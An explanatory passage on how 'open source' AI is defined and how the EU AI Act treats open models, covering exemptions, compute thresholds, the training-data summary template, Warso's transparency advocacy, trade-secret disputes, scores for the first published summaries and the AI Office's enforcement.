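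They found two groups of "purists" about the term "open source". One group wanted everything needed to rebuild a model to be open, including the data. The other applied the traditional rules for software so literally that it required only the code for running the model. Its members compared weights to a program's icons, which users may replace with their own and which don't have to be open.

The "pragmatists" cared about what they could do with a release. Few of them could afford to retrain a large model, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with its weights. They valued privacy, low running costs and freedom from unannounced changes by a provider, and weights alone can provide all of these. Licence restrictions rarely bothered them, because the commercial limits were far above anything they expected to reach.

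Forum members also understood why companies released weights. They discussed how companies give software away to make money on related products, and noted that Meta had gained from the many projects built on Llama. They didn't consider this malicious as long as both sides benefited. Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should be more precise about what they call openwashing. That seems fair, since a label can hardly mislead people who know exactly what a company has withheld.

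The study can't show how common each view is, even on the forum, because it sampled the busiest discussions and a single researcher coded them. Its subjects had also chosen a forum devoted to running models, which requires weights. Warso was concerned with people who want to study models and with the power of the companies that make them. People affected by AI systems, such as patients whose hospital uses one, also have an interest in the training data but are unlikely to post on r/LocalLLaMA.

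## How does the EU AI Act treat openness, and what did Warso want it to require?

Warso said that one reason companies call their models open source is that the EU's AI Act treats open-source AI favourably. How favourably depends on what they release. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are built into many of these products. It adds stricter rules for GPAI models with systemic risk, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

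### Exemptions for open systems and models

Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses, and social scoring among nine prohibited practices. A volunteer who publishes an open-source program for tagging holiday photos therefore has no obligations under the Act, but one whose program ranks job applicants must follow the same rules as a commercial vendor. An open-source chatbot must tell people that they are talking to a machine.

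Not all of these rules apply yet. The transparency rules took effect in August 2026, reports 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The high-risk rules will follow in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of this number is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the small units of text that a model takes in. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives:

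6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This model is well above the threshold. It is below the higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, beyond which the Act presumes systemic risk, and would need about 14 times as much training text to reach it.

The table shows what the provider of a GPAI model, usually its developer, must do. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules.

| Obligation | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
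|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | yes | no | yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if from outside the EU | yes | no | yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack | no | no | yes |

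Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this includes open-source models.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and economic growth, and a model whose weights, architecture and instructions for use are public is already highly transparent, according to recital 102. But according to recital 104, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. Providers of open models therefore still need a copyright policy and a training data summary. On this point EU lawmakers accepted Warso's view that people can't learn enough about a model from its weights.

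### Does the exemption reward secrecy?

Keller thought lawmakers should have exempted only open source AI systems, not models. In December 2023, days after they reached a deal on the Act, he wrote in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) that the compromise text already had light rules for most models and heavier ones for models with systemic risk. Well-run open source projects could easily have met the light rules because they document their work anyway. By exempting them, lawmakers let open models be less transparent and less well documented than proprietary ones. Keller warned that companies could adopt an open licence to avoid basic documentation while violating the spirit of open source.

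The final Act kept the exemption for models, and Keller's criticism still applies because technical documentation covers how a developer trained and tested a model, which nobody can reconstruct from the weights. But the exemption helps the largest companies less than he feared, because their most advanced models probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and so don't qualify.

The Act also didn't fully settle which licences count. In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about companies that called their AI open source while restricting its use. In the letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues singled out Meta for the limits in its Llama licence. They also objected that companies were withholding code and information about training data, which smaller firms need to assess legal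 risks. They asked the Commission to state that such systems are not open source under the Act. The OSI hosts the letter but didn't write it. Jordan Maris, the OSI's policy analyst, also called the exemption imprecise in *Why Europe needs the OSAID* and said that companies had exploited it for openwashing.

Three months later, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) met the first of these demands. A licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that allows only non-commercial use, or that sets a user threshold as Llama's does, doesn't qualify. Following recital 103, the guidelines also exclude models that the provider monetises, for instance by charging businesses but not academics, though providers may still sell optional support. If people have to hand over personal data to get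 a model, the Commission treats this as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for security.

The guidelines didn't meet the demand about code and data. To qualify for the exemption, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training code or data. The guidelines also accept licences with proportionate restrictions on uses that would put public safety, security or fundamental rights at significant risk, whereas the OSAID accepts no restrictions on use.

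### Three releases compared

Suppose three American companies each offer an 8-billion-parameter model like the one above in the EU, free of charge. Company A publishes the weights under its own licence, which excludes businesses with more than 700 million users. Company B publishes the weights under Apache 2.0, with a description of the architecture and instructions for use. Company C publishes everything that B does, and also releases all its training code and data under open licences.

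| | A: custom licence | B: Apache licence | C: full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source under the OSAID? | no: restrictive licence, no training code or data information | no: no training code or data information | yes |
| Exempt as open source under the Act? | no | yes | yes |
| Technical documentation, information for other companies and EU representative | required | not required | not required |
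| Copyright policy and training data summary | required | required | required |

The OSAID puts A and B in one category and C in another, but the Act groups B with C. Company C gets no legal advantage for publishing its data, although it will find the summary easier to write. If each company had used more than 10²⁵ operations to train its model, none would be exempt.

B's case shows why the training data summary mattered so much to Warso. B can call its model open source under EU law without releasing any data, and the summary is the only requirement in the table that makes B tell the public what it trained the model on.

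### What the summary is for

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary but left it to the AI Office to draw up a template. According to Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (2024), the requirement began as a demand from copyright holders' organisations. Warso wanted it to serve many more people. In June 2024 she was the lead author of a policy brief with Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation and Keller. In it, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed*, relied on recital 107, which says the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights. The word "including" implies that there are others, and the brief described several:

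- EU law lets copyright holders opt out of having their works mined for data. To check whether a developer respected this, they need to know what it used.
- People have a right to see, correct and delete personal data that companies hold about them. The brief argued that this matters even if a model never repeats the data, because the European Court of Human Rights regards merely storing private information as an interference with privacy.
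- Researchers can't repeat an experiment or test a company's claims without good documentation of the data.
- Bias in one model can spread to every product that companies build on it. Someone who suffers discrimination may need to know about the data to prove their case.
- Secrecy gives established companies an advantage, since new ones can't tell where good data comes from or who has already licensed it.

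The brief also mentions consumers and children.

Recital 107 gives Warso less support on how detailed the summary should be. It says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. The brief argued that a summary still needs enough technical detail to be useful. That is reasonable, but the recital gave the Commission good grounds to ask for less than Warso wanted.

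### The blueprint and the Commission's template

The brief came with a proposed template. After a workshop and comments from experts, Warso, Gahntz and Keller published a second version in September 2024, *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*, which dropped a question about ethical review. In January 2025, the AI Office presented its first outline, under which developers would name only datasets above a 5% threshold. In Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), Warso and Gahntz objected that a developer could split a large dataset by language until each part fell below the threshold. They also noted that video files are much larger than text, so a single threshold would leave text datasets unnamed.

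The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) followed in July. It lowered the threshold to 3%, applied it separately to each type of content, or modality, and told providers not to split datasets. In other respects it asks for much less than the blueprint:

| | Blueprint | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | works, tokens and gigabytes | one of three broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text |
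| Public datasets | all, with the size of each and its share of the total | names of those above 3%, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | source, licence and whether the deal is exclusive | whether there are any deals with copyright holders, and for which modalities |
| Scraped websites | the top 5 percent or 100,000 domains for each modality | the top 10% of domains, or for small companies 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
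| Data processing | filtering, anonymisation, sampling and labelling | copyright opt-outs and removal of illegal content |

Warso alone wrote Open Future's response, *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). She said the Commission had adopted the brief's list of interests and its categories of data sources, but had required less detail under pressure from industry. The Commission's list closely matches the brief's. But the Commission also drew on more than 430 responses to a consultation and later comments from 111 stakeholders, so it is hard to say how much of the template came from Warso and her colleagues.

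Her most specific complaint was about how developers list scraped websites. Under the template, they list the largest domains "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", which she thought companies could read as asking for a single combined list. Suppose a developer scrapes text from 900 websites and images from 100, and each text site supplies more data than any image site. Under the blueprint, the developer would list the top 5 percent of sites for each modality, which is 45 text sites and five image sites. A combined list of the top 10 percent would contain 100 sites, all of them text, so photographers could not learn from it which image sites were scraped.

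The word "representative" seems to rule out such an extreme result. But Warso is right that the template doesn't specify how to compare text with images, so developers can choose the measure that lets them disclose the least. The blueprint also doesn't specify whether 5 percent or 100,000 applies when the two differ.

### The argument over trade secrets

The Commission says that, to protect trade secrets, it left out details such as the exact mix of data. Companies had pressed for this. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that trade secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs". Warso and Gahntz had answered this argument in Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (December 2024).

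They pointed out that EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. They argued that data from public websites isn't secret. Even where a company's data is secret, a summary doesn't let anyone reconstruct it and may have little value to a competitor. And if something in the summary counts as a trade secret, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest.

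The last argument is the strongest. The first is weaker because a company's choice of public sources can be a valuable secret even if anyone can visit the websites. Warso and Gahntz also said the summary would help start-ups find good data, so at least some of its contents would be valuable to competitors. But this doesn't justify protecting trade secrets "at all costs", since the Act directed the Commission to weigh them against other people's rights.

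The Commission's treatment of licensed data shows that it put copyright holders' rights first. It asked for little information about this data because copyright holders already know about the deals they have signed. That reasoning may satisfy a publisher, but it doesn't help a researcher looking for bias or a start-up that wants to know which archives are still available.

### The first summaries

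The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models. They found four from smaller developers and also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but wasn't presented as the required summary.

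The researchers divided the template into 242 items. They scored each answer 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and gave more weight to the more important items. "Transparency" combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" combines accessibility and ease of understanding.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
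| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Warso had warned that companies could answer the template's questions with boilerplate, and Microsoft did so in its document for Phi-4. In response to the question about data sources, it wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

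The high scores are less informative about Warso's main complaint because they measure how well developers answered the template's questions, not whether those questions were sufficient. Bria scored well partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. The study also isn't independent of Warso's campaign, since Gahntz co-wrote the blueprint. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. Still, the finding that none of the six large companies had published a summary doesn't depend on the scoring.

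### Enforcement

This is partly because the AI Office couldn't penalise anyone until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Warso had criticised both delays. She noted that the grace period for existing models covered those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and warned that companies might extend it by presenting new models as updates to old ones.

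The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some hadn't published the training data form. By then many developers had provided only cursory information about their data, or none. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

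A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still doesn't answer. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves, including the duty to publish a summary, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. 高 reports that anyone can now file a complaint with the AI Office. The people whose interests Warso listed can therefore challenge a missing or empty summary.
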